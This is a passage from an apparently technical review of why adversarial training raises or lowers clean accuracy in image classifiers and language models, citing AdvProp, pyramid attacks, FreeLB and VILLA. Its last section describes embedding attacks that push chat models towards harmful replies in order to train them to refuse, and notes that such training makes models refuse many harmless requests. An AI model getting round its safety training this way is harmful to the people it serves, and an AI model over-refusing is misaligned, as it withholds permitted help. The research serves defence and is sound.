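Goodfellow and colleagues had used nearly the same sum. The new part is how AdvProp rescales signals in batch normalisation.

Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 on unaltered images and 2 on altered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. Rescaling with these values centres the signal on −0.7 for unaltered images and +0.7 for altered ones, so later layers have to process two groups with different means. If each kind of image is rescaled with its own mean and standard deviation, the signal is centred on 0 for both.

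AdvProp therefore gives the network a second, auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers. For each batch, training goes as follows:

1. Attack the unaltered images with PGD, running the network with its auxiliary layers.
2. Run the unaltered images through the network with its main layers, and the altered images with its auxiliary layers.
3. Add the two losses and update the network. All other layers are shared.

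After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the network classifies every image with the main ones.

The table shows clean accuracy on ImageNet for ordinary training and for AdvProp with two attack strengths.

| Network | Ordinary | AdvProp, ε = 1/255 | AdvProp, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
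| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Larger networks gained more and tolerated stronger attacks. B0 gained 0.3 points with the weak attack and lost 0.2 with the strong one. The small networks' gains amount to 50 to 200 images out of 50,000, and Xie and colleagues picked the best budget for each network on those same images, so these gains may be partly luck. B7's gain is less likely to be luck, because all four budgets they compared across the family raised its accuracy by at least half a point.

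B3 lost 3.5 points of accuracy when it trained only on images altered with a budget of 4/255. The same attack did not lower its accuracy when training also included unaltered images and kept separate statistics for the two kinds of image. So the size of the perturbation can't by itself explain why pixel-space adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

The benefit of separate statistics depends on the network. With shared statistics, mixed training lowered the accuracy of four ResNets by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which keeps the statistics separate, raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. But B7 reached 85.1% with shared statistics, almost as high as with AdvProp.

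Xie and colleagues think large networks learn to represent unaltered and adversarial images in similar ways. As evidence, they classified unaltered images using the auxiliary layers instead of the main ones, keeping all other weights the same. Accuracy dropped by 3.4 points for B0 but only 1.9 for B7. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, since even ResNet-200 lost accuracy with shared statistics.

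AdvProp's gains also overlap with those of ordinary data augmentation, which trains on rotated, sheared or recoloured copies of images. On a B7 with only basic augmentation, AdvProp added 0.9 points and AutoAugment, a stronger augmentation scheme, added 0.5. Together they added 1.2, slightly less than the sum of their separate gains.

### What the gain costs

AdvProp needs more computation than ordinary training, which uses one pass per image. With a K-step attack, AdvProp uses K passes to build the perturbation, one to train on the altered image and one to train on the original. With K = 5, it needs seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

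Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, tried to find out which parts are worth paying for. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2 | 1× |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0 | 7× |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 77.5 | 3× |
| One-step attack on only 20% of images | 76.6 | 1.2× |
| Fast AdvProp | 76.5 | 1× |
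| AdvProp, one-step attack, fewer passes | 73.9 | 1× |

The weaker attack gave higher clean accuracy, but the five-step attack protected better against blur, snow and similar corruptions. Fast AdvProp attacks a fraction of the images and reuses the attack's gradients to update the network. With the same training compute, it improved on ordinary training by only 0.3 points.

AdvProp's larger gains may therefore come from extra computation. A fairer baseline would be a model given longer ordinary training, like the 1.6-million-step BERT in Liu and colleagues' experiments. In *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues (2022) report that adversarial training improves an ordinary ViT-B/16 but more training time does not, so computation isn't the explanation for that network at least.

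### Pyramid attacks on vision transformers

Vision transformers have no batch normalisation, so AdvProp doesn't apply to them directly. Herrmann and colleagues kept the sum of the losses on clean and adversarial images but changed the attack.

A pixel attack can change each pixel independently, so it can destroy an object's appearance if it is allowed to make large changes. Changing the brightness of a whole photograph may alter the pixel values far more, yet the object stays recognisable because all the pixels change together. The pyramid attack combines both kinds of change. It adds one perturbation that is constant within blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, another that is constant within 16 by 16 blocks, and a third that varies from pixel to pixel.

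The limits are much looser for the coarse changes. Single pixels may shift by up to 6 levels out of 255, small blocks by up to 60, and large blocks by up to 120, nearly half the full range. But a 224 by 224 image has only 49 large blocks, so the attacker has few choices at that scale.

The choice of attack also matters. The usual attack raises the loss on the correct label, so the perturbation depends on that label and can reveal it. The network then learns to infer the label from the perturbation and classifies altered images more accurately than unaltered ones. Herrmann and colleagues avoid this by picking a random label and altering the image to make the network more likely to predict it.

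Dropout also affects clean accuracy. Researchers usually switch it off for the altered images, so those images train the whole network while the unaltered ones train a random part of it. The whole network classifies test images, so this arrangement favours accuracy on altered images over accuracy on clean ones. Herrmann and colleagues used the same dropout selection for the attack and both losses, and did the same with stochastic depth, which skips whole layers at random.

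These are the results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R.

| Training | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.92 | 38.24 |
| Random pixel noise | 79.72 | 39.01 |
| Random pyramid noise | 80.06 | 39.78 |
| Pixel attack | 80.42 | 45.39 |
| Attack on 16 × 16 blocks only | 81.20 | 42.87 |
| Pyramid attack | 81.71 | 47.66 |
| Pixel attack, no dropout on altered images | 79.35 | 47.83 |
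| Pyramid attack, no dropout on altered images | 79.43 | 52.34 |

Training with the pyramid attack raised accuracy by 1.8 points when dropout was matched, but lowered it by half a point without matched dropout. Random pyramid noise raised accuracy by only 0.1 points, so nearly all of the improvement came from choosing the noise's direction adversarially. In DAT, by contrast, most of ResNet50's small gain remained when the swaps were random or absent.

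When Herrmann and colleagues increased the total size of a pixel attack, accuracy fell beyond a certain point, whereas the pyramid attack worked best with large perturbations. This supports the idea that altered inputs help when they still match their labels. The pyramid result also raises a problem for Mao and colleagues' view that discreteness is the way to get such inputs, because every value in a pyramid perturbation is continuous.

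The benefit varied with the network and with the rest of the training recipe:

| Network | Ordinary | Pixel attack | Pyramid attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 79.92 | 80.42 | 81.71 |
| Discrete ViT | 79.88 | 80.08 | 80.43 |
| ResNet-50, separate statistics | 76.70 | 77.37 | 77.48 |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.27 | 77.17 | 79.29 |
| ViT-Ti/16, weak augmentation | 63.58 | 64.66 | 65.49 |
| ViT-Ti/16, stronger augmentation | 64.27 | 62.78 | 65.61 |

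Discrete ViT, the network of Mao, Jiang and colleagues that receives visual words, gained less accuracy from adversarial training than the ordinary ViT-B/16, which starts from almost the same accuracy. With the pyramid attack, Discrete ViT gained 0.6 points and ViT-B/16 gained 1.8. With the pixel attack, they gained 0.2 and 0.5. This is some evidence against the discrete-input explanation, under which Discrete ViT should have gained more. It is one of the few direct comparisons available, but it isn't decisive, because the attacker perturbed the picture and not the visual words, and many small changes to a picture leave its words the same.

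The pixel attack made ViT-Ti/16, a very small transformer, more accurate when the ordinary augmentation was weak and less accurate when it was strong. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a small network struggles to learn from strong augmentation and an attack together. Researchers who add adversarial training to a recipe tuned for ordinary training may therefore see a drop in accuracy that weaker augmentation would have avoided.

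*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) learns a single pyramid perturbation for the whole dataset and adds it to every image. At a fixed budget of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points under one augmentation scheme, where ordinary training reached 72.9%, and by 0.4 points under another, where ordinary training reached 79.8%. Under the first scheme, attacking each image separately with a single step gained only 0.6 points and took longer, so the attack evidently doesn't have to be tailored to each image. The smaller gain over the stronger baseline also suggests that adversarial training and augmentation provide some of the same benefit.

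### Larger gains on unfamiliar data

The gains are often several times larger on images that differ from the training set. AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet, but by 7.0 on ImageNet-A (a set of difficult photographs) and 4.8 on images with altered textures. Accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these other kinds of images can also move in opposite directions. For ViT-B/16, the pyramid attack without matched dropout gave the highest score on ImageNet-R and one of the lowest on ImageNet.

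In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained two networks to recognise bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of how a sound's pitch and loudness change over time. Each training recording focuses on one bird, while the test recordings come from microphones left running outdoors and include wind, other noise and several birds calling at once.

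Training added a penalty to the ordinary loss when an attack that altered the spectrogram changed the network's predictions. Averaged over seven test sites, mean average precision over species, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for a version that compares sounds with learned examples. Training against a second kind of attack, which altered the spectrogram to change the network's internal representation as much as possible, gave smaller gains of about 0.01 and 0.03.

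The biggest improvement was at the noisy site PER, from 0.25 to 0.32 for the second network. At NBP, where ordinary training already scored 0.68, neither network improved by more than 0.01. Heinrich and colleagues estimated how much each site's recordings differed from the training data and found that sites that differed more tended to improve more. The correlation was 0.43 for the main attack and 0.75 for the other, but with only seven sites, the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

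Spectrogram values are continuous, so this is another gain without discrete inputs. It is only weak evidence about clean accuracy, because the test recordings come from a different source. The method also perturbed the networks' weights during training, while the ordinary training it was compared with perturbed neither weights nor inputs, so some of the gain may come from perturbing the weights.

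Adversarial pretraining can also help when a network is later fine-tuned on a new dataset. Herrmann and colleagues pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-21K, which has more images and classes than ImageNet, and then fine-tuned it on unperturbed ImageNet images. Accuracy was 84.42% with ordinary pretraining, 84.82% with the pixel attack and 85.35% with the pyramid attack. ALUM took the same approach in language, and its advantage also lasted through ordinary fine-tuning.

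### Which parts of the recipe recur in language

The most consistent factor in the gains described here is training on unaltered inputs, which was absent only from Tsipras and colleagues' experiments with few examples. Miyato and colleagues' text classifiers, SMART and ALUM also keep a loss on unaltered text. FreeLB is a partial exception, but in the setting described for MNLI, half of each update comes from text with only a little random noise added. Much of the supposed contrast between images and language is therefore a comparison of image networks trained only on attacked inputs with language models trained on a mixture.

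Including unaltered images does not guarantee a gain. Xie and colleagues' ResNets lost accuracy on a mixture, as did Tsipras and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

Batch normalisation explains some of those losses, and language models largely avoid the problem. Transformers such as BERT normalise each token's signals separately, so altered texts can't distort the statistics for unaltered ones. AdvProp had to add that protection. But batch normalisation doesn't explain every loss, because the pixel attack also lowered the accuracy of MLP-Mixer, which doesn't use it, by 1.1 points.

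The handling of dropout is a closer parallel. Zhu and colleagues found that FreeLB's gain on CoLA doubled when the same units stayed off in every attack step. Herrmann and colleagues found that matching dropout changed a loss in accuracy to a gain. Someone who tried either method with the usual dropout settings could wrongly conclude that adversarial training doesn't help.

AdvProp and the language methods built on BERT and RoBERTa all use large networks, but adversarial training can help smaller ones too. ViT-Ti/16 gained up to 1.9 points, and Miyato and colleagues' LSTM was small by later standards.

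Larger perturbations can also improve accuracy. AdvProp's best result for B7 came from a budget of 6/255, which raised accuracy to 85.3%, and the pyramid attack allows far larger changes. Whether a perturbation helps depends on how much it disturbs the content of an input, which a single number such as ε measures poorly, especially for embeddings.

One remaining difference is that language models are perturbed at their embeddings, which are learned, while image classifiers are usually perturbed at their pixels, which are fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues tried perturbing the hidden layers of image networks, which are also learned, and found that networks with unbounded activations made them very large, so the perturbation had little effect. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to prevent this. In models that take a picture and text together, researchers have perturbed the word embeddings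 and the features that another network extracts from regions of the picture, but not the pixels. Perturbing the two in turn worked slightly better than perturbing both at once.

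## Could data size, pretraining or perturbation size explain the contrast instead?

Perturbation size explains much of the accuracy that image classifiers lose, but less of what language models gain. Small datasets and pretraining may each contribute to that gain. The usual image and language experiments differ in all three respects, so comparing them can't separate these factors from the effect of discrete inputs.

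### Budgets chosen for different purposes

Image researchers usually fix the maximum perturbation size, ε, in advance at a level that people barely notice, and accept the clean accuracy that results. Language researchers have no such standard, so they can choose the ε that gives the best accuracy. For FreeLB, the best ε that Zhu and colleagues found ranged from 0.01 to 0.6, depending on the task.

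This difference could produce the contrast even if images and text responded to perturbations in the same way. Suppose that for both, a small budget helps slightly and a large one hurts. A researcher who searches for the best budget will report a gain, while one who fixes a large budget will report a loss. If no budget helps, the search will settle near zero, where adversarial training is almost the same as ordinary training, so the two will perform about equally.

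*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports the clean accuracy of ImageNet networks trained with many perturbation budgets, which shows how much the choice of budget matters. In the table, ε is the maximum total length of the perturbation, and the two WRN networks are wider versions of ResNet-50.

| Network | Ordinary | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
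|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79 | 69.90 | 69.24 | 68.77 | 65.49 | 62.32 | 53.12 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80 | 75.68 | 75.76 | 74.78 | 73.16 | 70.43 | 62.83 |
| WRN-50-2 | 76.97 | 77.25 | 77.26 | 76.74 | 75.11 | 73.41 | 66.90 |
| WRN-50-4 | 77.91 | 78.02 | 77.87 | 77.64 | 76.52 | 75.51 | 69.67 |

The networks lose between 8 and 17 points with ε = 3, but with the best budget ε for each network, the change is between −0.04 and +0.29 points. The loss on ImageNet therefore disappears if researchers choose ε the way language researchers do. These budgets are tiny, though. A perturbation with a total length of 0.03, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, changes each value by about a fiftieth of one brightness level.

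Under the more common per-pixel limit of 8/255, the three networks tested scored 16 to 28 points lower than with ordinary training. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also falls steadily as the limit rises. *SORA* (2026) reports that N-FGSM, a one-step training method, reached 87.4% at 4/255, 79.1% at 8/255, 69.4% at 12/255 and 61.2% at 16/255.

A network trained with a large perturbation budget can also fail to withstand perturbations of that size. MultiGrad, another method in the same experiment, kept 74.9% clean accuracy at 16/255 but had zero robust accuracy against PGD. Some methods that preserve clean accuracy at a large budget may therefore have failed to make the network robust.

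*Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* gives a theoretical reason to prefer small perturbation budgets. It argues that clean accuracy tends to be better when the perturbed training inputs are distributed similarly to the original ones, and it advises against perturbations that move inputs far off the data manifold. The argument applies to any kind of input.

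### What the budget leaves unexplained

The best perturbation budgets on ImageNet raised accuracy by an average of 0.1 points over ordinary training. That is not far below the 0.3 points FreeLB added to RoBERTa's GLUE test score, but well below the gain of about one point it gave BERT-base. A small budget can prevent a loss, but something else must produce the larger gains.

Adversarial training also seems to help over a wider range of perturbation budgets in language than in vision. Altinisik and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy with a total budget of 0.003, and Zhu and colleagues did so with budgets 50 to 200 times larger. FreeLB++, which doesn't limit perturbation size, beat ordinary training on IMDB by about a point. On ImageNet, increasing the budget a hundredfold, from 0.03 to 3, changed WRN-50-2's gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 10. The language results come from different studies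 with different settings, so they are weaker evidence than a sweep of budgets within one study would be.

Perturbations of text and images can be roughly compared by measuring both in standard deviations of the input values. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to a standard deviation of 1 and used an ε of 5 on film reviews. An average review has about 61,000 embedding values, so a perturbation spread evenly over them moves each by 0.02 standard deviations. ImageNet pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the equivalent shift per pixel value is about 1.2/255.

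In the ImageNet sweep, a perturbation budget of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for WRN-50-2, 3.8 for ResNet-50 and 6.3 for ResNet-18. Miyato and colleagues' text classifier gained 1.2 points with a perturbation of about the same relative size, so perturbation size alone probably doesn't explain the contrast. But the image networks trained only on attacked images, while the text classifier also trained on unaltered reviews. AdvProp gained accuracy at 1/255 when it trained on both attacked and unaltered images. Small perturbations and mixed training together explain much more of the contrast than either does alone.

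### Do small datasets gain most?

Adversarial training might help language models because researchers often fine-tune them on small datasets, which are easy to overfit.

Zhu and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether data size explains the contrast. The table shows FreeLB's gain, in points, on eight GLUE tasks ordered by training-set size. ALBERT is a later relative of BERT.

| Task | Training examples | RoBERTa-large, development | ALBERT, development | BERT-base, test |
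|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | +2.5 | +0.7 | +3.7 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | +0.7 | +1.5 | −1.3 |
| STS-B | 7,000 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.4 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| QNLI | 108,000 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| QQP | 364,000 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Small datasets gain more on average. For RoBERTa, the mean gain is 1.8 points on the four smallest datasets and 0.3 on the four largest. The figures are 1.0 and 0.2 for ALBERT, and 1.4 and 0.7 for BERT-base. But the pattern depends heavily on RTE and CoLA, and the only loss is on MRPC, the second-smallest dataset.

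Part of the pattern comes from tuning. Suppose a researcher tries five equally good settings, runs each five times and keeps the one with the highest median. On RTE, where FreeLB's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, this would raise the median score by about 0.7 points by chance. On QQP, where the standard deviation is 0.03, it would add about 0.02. RTE's development set also has fewer than 300 examples, so a gain of 2.5 points is about seven more correct answers.

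The size of FreeLB's gain on RTE also depends on the baseline. Zhu and colleagues measured a gain of 2.5 points over their own runs of RoBERTa, which scored 85.6. The gain over the published score of 86.6 is 1.5 points. For QNLI, QQP and MNLI, they compared FreeLB only with published scores.

The results on RTE are another hint that data size matters. For the test submissions on RTE, MRPC and STS-B, Zhu and colleagues started from models already fine-tuned on MNLI's 393,000 examples, and FreeLB's gain on RTE was 0.5 points instead of 2.5. Those submissions were also ensembles, so the additional data may not be why the gain was smaller. Training on subsets of MNLI with the same settings would give a much clearer answer.

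Data size alone can't explain the contrast with images. SST-2, QNLI, QQP and MNLI all have more training examples than CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. FreeLB gave small gains on all four, while adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points or more.

### When a small sample makes things worse

Tsipras and colleagues say the gains they found with few training images arise only when a good ordinary classifier must also ignore the perturbations to some extent. They suggest that ignoring them matters less on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet than on MNIST, where the gain was clearest.

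If the perturbations hide information about the class, a small sample can make adversarial training more harmful. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for a linear classifier. In the paper's model, one feature gives the class exactly, and all the others are random noise. The attacker can only push the informative feature towards the boundary between the classes, not across it.

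For example, suppose the informative feature is +6 or −6, there are 9,999 noise features with a standard deviation of 1, and the perturbation budget in training is 4.5. With 100 training examples, the noise differs so much between examples that a classifier can separate the training set using noise alone. The attack shrinks the informative feature from 6 to 1.5, so the classifier relies more on the noise it has memorised.

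Their formula gives a clean error of about 0.02% for ordinary training in this case and about 18% for adversarial training. With 1,000 examples, the error after adversarial training falls to about 0.2%. The informative feature is perfectly robust throughout, so the loss comes entirely from the shortage of data, unlike in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect in photographs when the attacker covered part of a CIFAR-10 image with a small black square, or darkened or blurred a picture of a bird. With 20 bird photographs, adversarial training against changes in lighting raised clean error so much that robust accuracy fell, but with more than about 200 it improved robust accuracy. The bird classifier started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining didn't prevent the drop.

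*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2021) shows that the effect of more data depends on the perturbation size. For a linear classifier whose classes follow normal distributions, more data always lowers the clean loss when the attacker is weak, but eventually raises it when the attacker is strong. In an intermediate range of attacker strength, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data is added.

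In the simplest case there is one feature, with a mean of 1 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 2. Training uses the feature only if its average over the training examples exceeds the budget, because otherwise the attacker can cancel it. With a budget of 1.2 and four examples, the average exceeds 1.2 in the right direction 42% of the time, by chance. With 100 examples, the average is usually closer to 1, so this happens only 16% of the time. With 1,000, it almost never happens, so the classifier nearly always ignores a useful feature. Min and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks are seldom this strong, but they see similar behaviour in Tsipras and colleagues' results on MNIST.

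Data size and perturbation size are therefore hard to separate as explanations. A small dataset favours adversarial training when the perturbations preserve class information, as small changes to the embeddings probably do, but it can make adversarial training more harmful when the perturbations remove some of that information.

### Language models can memorise the attacks

Models can memorise the altered examples used in adversarial training, which they shouldn't be able to do if adversarial training works by preventing overfitting. In *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhu and Rao (2023) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 for 100 passes through the data, using FreeLB and two related methods with ten attack steps. The loss on attacked training texts fell almost to zero within a few passes, while the loss on attacked test texts kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting.

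They then attacked the training texts again from new random starting points. The models trained with FreeLB and with one of the other methods still did well, so these models had learned more than the exact perturbations used in training. But the loss rose sharply and accuracy dropped against attacks with more than ten steps.

Common remedies helped little. More dropout lowered the loss on attacked test texts but also lowered accuracy on them, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, didn't stop the rise. Flooding worked better. It replaces the loss J₀ with

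$$J = |J_0 - b| + b,$$

where b is a small constant such as 0.1. Once the loss falls below b, the update reverses direction and pushes it back up, so the model never fits the training examples perfectly. Flooding without adversarial training didn't raise BERT's clean accuracy, which was 91.97% without it and between 91.76% and 91.97% with it. Limiting how closely a model fits its training data is therefore not enough to reproduce the gain from perturbing embeddings.

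Image classifiers also show robust overfitting, so it can't by itself explain why the two fields get different results. It may still contribute, because language researchers usually fine-tune for only a few passes over the data, while image researchers train for many. A fair comparison would need to measure clean accuracy throughout both kinds of training.

### Does pretraining remove the conflict?

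Liu and colleagues hypothesize that adversarial pretraining on unlabelled text reconciles accuracy with robustness, and they cite early results from robust self-training in support. They also observe that most research on the conflict between the two concerns training on labelled data.

In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier labels extra inputs, and a robust classifier trains on them, as in Raghunathan and colleagues' staircase problem. Min and colleagues describe a later analysis by Raghunathan's group, in which robust self-training reduced robust error in linear regression without sacrificing accuracy on unaltered inputs.

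This evidence suggests that more data can reduce or remove the loss from adversarial training, but it doesn't explain why adversarial training would produce a better model than ordinary training, as it did with ALUM. ALUM's gains also extended to text unlike its pretraining data. Liu and colleagues pretrained models on Wikipedia and tested how well they found the names of genes, diseases and other biological terms in research papers. On three datasets, ALUM scored 1.4, 2.3 and 0.8 points higher than a BERT model pretrained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps.

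Adversarial pretraining can produce gains on images too, even with labelled data. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* took networks adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them normally on other datasets. Training with perturbations of up to 8/255 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 21 points. After fine-tuning, however, the network reached 98.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.1% for a normally pretrained one, and 86.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 84.8%.

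The benefit depends on the new dataset. A DenseNet pretrained with a total budget of 3 gained 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on CIFAR-100, but lost 0.4 to 2.7 points on five datasets of flowers, pets, cars and other objects. CIFAR images are tiny, and when the researchers shrank images from other datasets to the same size, the best budgets resembled those for CIFAR. Small images contain little fine detail, so a network that ignores it may lose less on them.

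*Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) also found that a robust ImageNet network transfers well. The network had higher clean accuracy on CIFAR images than one adversarially fine-tuned on those images, and with very few images per class it did better on every measure, including robustness. But both networks in that comparison are robust, and, contrary to the other transfer study, the paper reports that an ordinary ImageNet network is a better starting point for clean accuracy.

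These results make the contrast between images and language look smaller. Researchers usually test a robust image classifier on the task it was adversarially trained for, but they test ALUM after ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks. When they test adversarially trained image networks the same way, those networks sometimes gain accuracy too.

Adversarial pretraining can't explain the gains from FreeLB or SMART, which perturb embeddings only during fine-tuning on labelled examples. But both methods start from pretrained models, which adversarial training may harm less. Consistent with this, training on synonym swaps lowered the IMDB accuracy of small networks without BERT-style pretraining by about four or five points, while BERT lost less than one point or gained slightly. The comparison is rough because the attacks differed. Pretraining also isn't necessary for a gain, since Kong and colleagues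 used adversarial training to improve graph networks trained from scratch.

### Does the attack need to be adversarial?

When Miyato and colleagues trained on IMDB with random noise in the embeddings, they got only about a sixth of the improvement that adversarial perturbations gave. This suggests that the gains depend on the adversarial direction and wouldn't come from just any disturbance of the embeddings. But they kept the noise the same length as the adversarial perturbations, which puts the noise at a disadvantage.

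For a small perturbation of length ε, an attack raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient g. Random noise z of the same length, in a space with D dimensions, changes it much less:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot z)^2\big] = \frac{\varepsilon^2\,\lVert g\rVert^2}{D}.$$

A text of 50 tokens with 1,024 values each has D = 51,200, so the typical change from random noise is about 226 times smaller than the change from an attack. But both changes grow with the length of the gradient, so penalising changes in the model's output under random noise encourages the same kind of smoothness as training on attacks. Larger noise or a heavier penalty can make up for some of the difference in strength.

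R3F, a fine-tuning method introduced in 2020, adds random noise to the embeddings and penalises the change in the model's predictions, much like SMART without the attack. Its reported GLUE development scores are close to SMART's on most tasks. NEFTune adds random noise to embeddings during instruction tuning. Its best-known gains are in graders' comparisons of the model's answers, so they are weak evidence about clean accuracy.

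Sharpness-aware minimisation keeps the adversarial search but perturbs the model's weights instead of its inputs:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert e\rVert_2\le\rho} L(\theta+e).$$

Here e is a small change to the weights and ρ limits its length. The aim is to find a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Researchers have reported that this method improves accuracy for both image classifiers and language models. Embedding-space training is closely related, because a language model's embeddings are among its weights. If every occurrence of a word received the same perturbation, perturbing the embeddings would be a special case of perturbing the weights.

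These methods suggest that smoothness explains part of the gain in language, whether or not the smoothness comes from an attack. The direction of the perturbation may still matter, since random noise gave almost none of the pyramid attack's gain on images.

### The comparison still missing

The closest existing comparison of images and text uses a single model that takes both. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies adversarial training to UNITER, a transformer that answers questions about pictures. The method, VILLA, combines the ordinary loss with an adversarial loss and a penalty on changes in the prediction, in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

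UNITER receives text as word embeddings and a picture as a list of feature vectors, one for each region, which a separate, fixed object detector computes. Gan and colleagues perturbed only the word embeddings, only the image features, or each in turn. VQA tests how well a model answers questions about pictures, and the VCR score counts an answer only if the model also picks the right justification.

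| What the attack perturbs | VQA, base model | VCR, base model | VQA, large model | VCR, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.70 | 57.31 | 73.82 | 62.15 |
| Word embeddings | 73.50 | 59.67 | 74.55 | 64.63 |
| Image features | 73.50 | 59.68 | 74.46 | 64.51 |
| Each in turn | 73.59 | 59.75 | 74.69 | 65.18 |

With the same model, data and objective, perturbing the image features helped as much as perturbing the word embeddings, to within 0.12 points. The image features were continuous, so this is strong evidence that adversarial training doesn't need discrete inputs to raise accuracy. They were also fixed, so the model improved without rearranging them, whereas Miyato and colleagues' classifier moved the embedding of "good" away from that of "bad".

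The experiment also shows why the objective has to match. When Gan and colleagues fine-tuned the base model with FreeLB, the VQA score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 for their own method. Adversarial fine-tuning alone raised the average score over six tasks by 0.8 points and adversarial pretraining alone raised it by 0.5, so most of the benefit didn't depend on adversarial pretraining.

However, the detector had already turned the pixels into descriptions of objects, and a small change to a description may be quite different from a small change to the pixels. Both kinds of input also went into the same transformer, so perturbing one could have made the model smoother for the other.

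No experiment described here compares pixels with text while matching the model, the amount of training data, the objective and the relative perturbation budget. Matching the budget is the hardest part. It could be measured in standard deviations or as a share of the distance to the nearest input with a different label. These two scales could give different answers, so the comparison would need to test a range of budgets on each, starting from zero.

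## Does the benefit hold for today's large language models?

For chat models, the benefit mostly disappears. Researchers now use adversarial training on them mainly to make them refuse harmful requests, even when someone has altered the requests to get round safety training. This usually lowers accuracy slightly on exam-style benchmarks and makes the model refuse many harmless requests. Language models that score text instead of writing it still often gain accuracy. The experiments cover open models of up to 14 billion parameters, so they are only indirect evidence about the largest current systems.

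### A new target for the same method

A classifier should give the same label when its input changes slightly. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that safety training instead treats a prompt as a possible trigger for a harmful reply, which the model must avoid whatever the prompt means and however it is worded.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted embedding perturbations to this aim. Each training example contains a harmful request x, a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y. The attack looks for the small change to the request's embeddings that makes the harmful reply most likely:

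$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th token. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely at the perturbed point, while a third term preserves ordinary behaviour:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^{*})+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{*})\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

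The third term is the utility loss, where u is an ordinary request and v is a helpful answer. Without it, a model could do well on the other two terms by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful example, and the refusal was always "Sorry, I can't do that."

They perturbed embeddings to save computation. R2D2, an earlier defence that trains on real altered text, needs about 2,570 passes through the model to build one attacked prompt, compared with 20 for an embedding attack. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the same reason. Researchers working on BERT, by contrast, perturbed embeddings to raise accuracy.

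The allowed perturbations are also larger. Xhonneux and colleagues let each token's embedding move by 5% to 30% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Miyato and colleagues' perturbation would move each word's embedding by about 2% if it were spread evenly over an average film review.

### What embedding attacks cost

The table shows results before and after training for five chat models. CAT is the method described above, and CAPO is a variant that replaces the utility loss with a penalty for drifting from the original model. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The harmless requests are 40 instructions such as "Tell me a story", phrased like the harmful ones in the training set. The last two columns give the success rates of two attacks on text. The first searches for token strings to add to a request, and the second uses another model to reword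 it.

| Model and method | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Added strings succeed | Rewording succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
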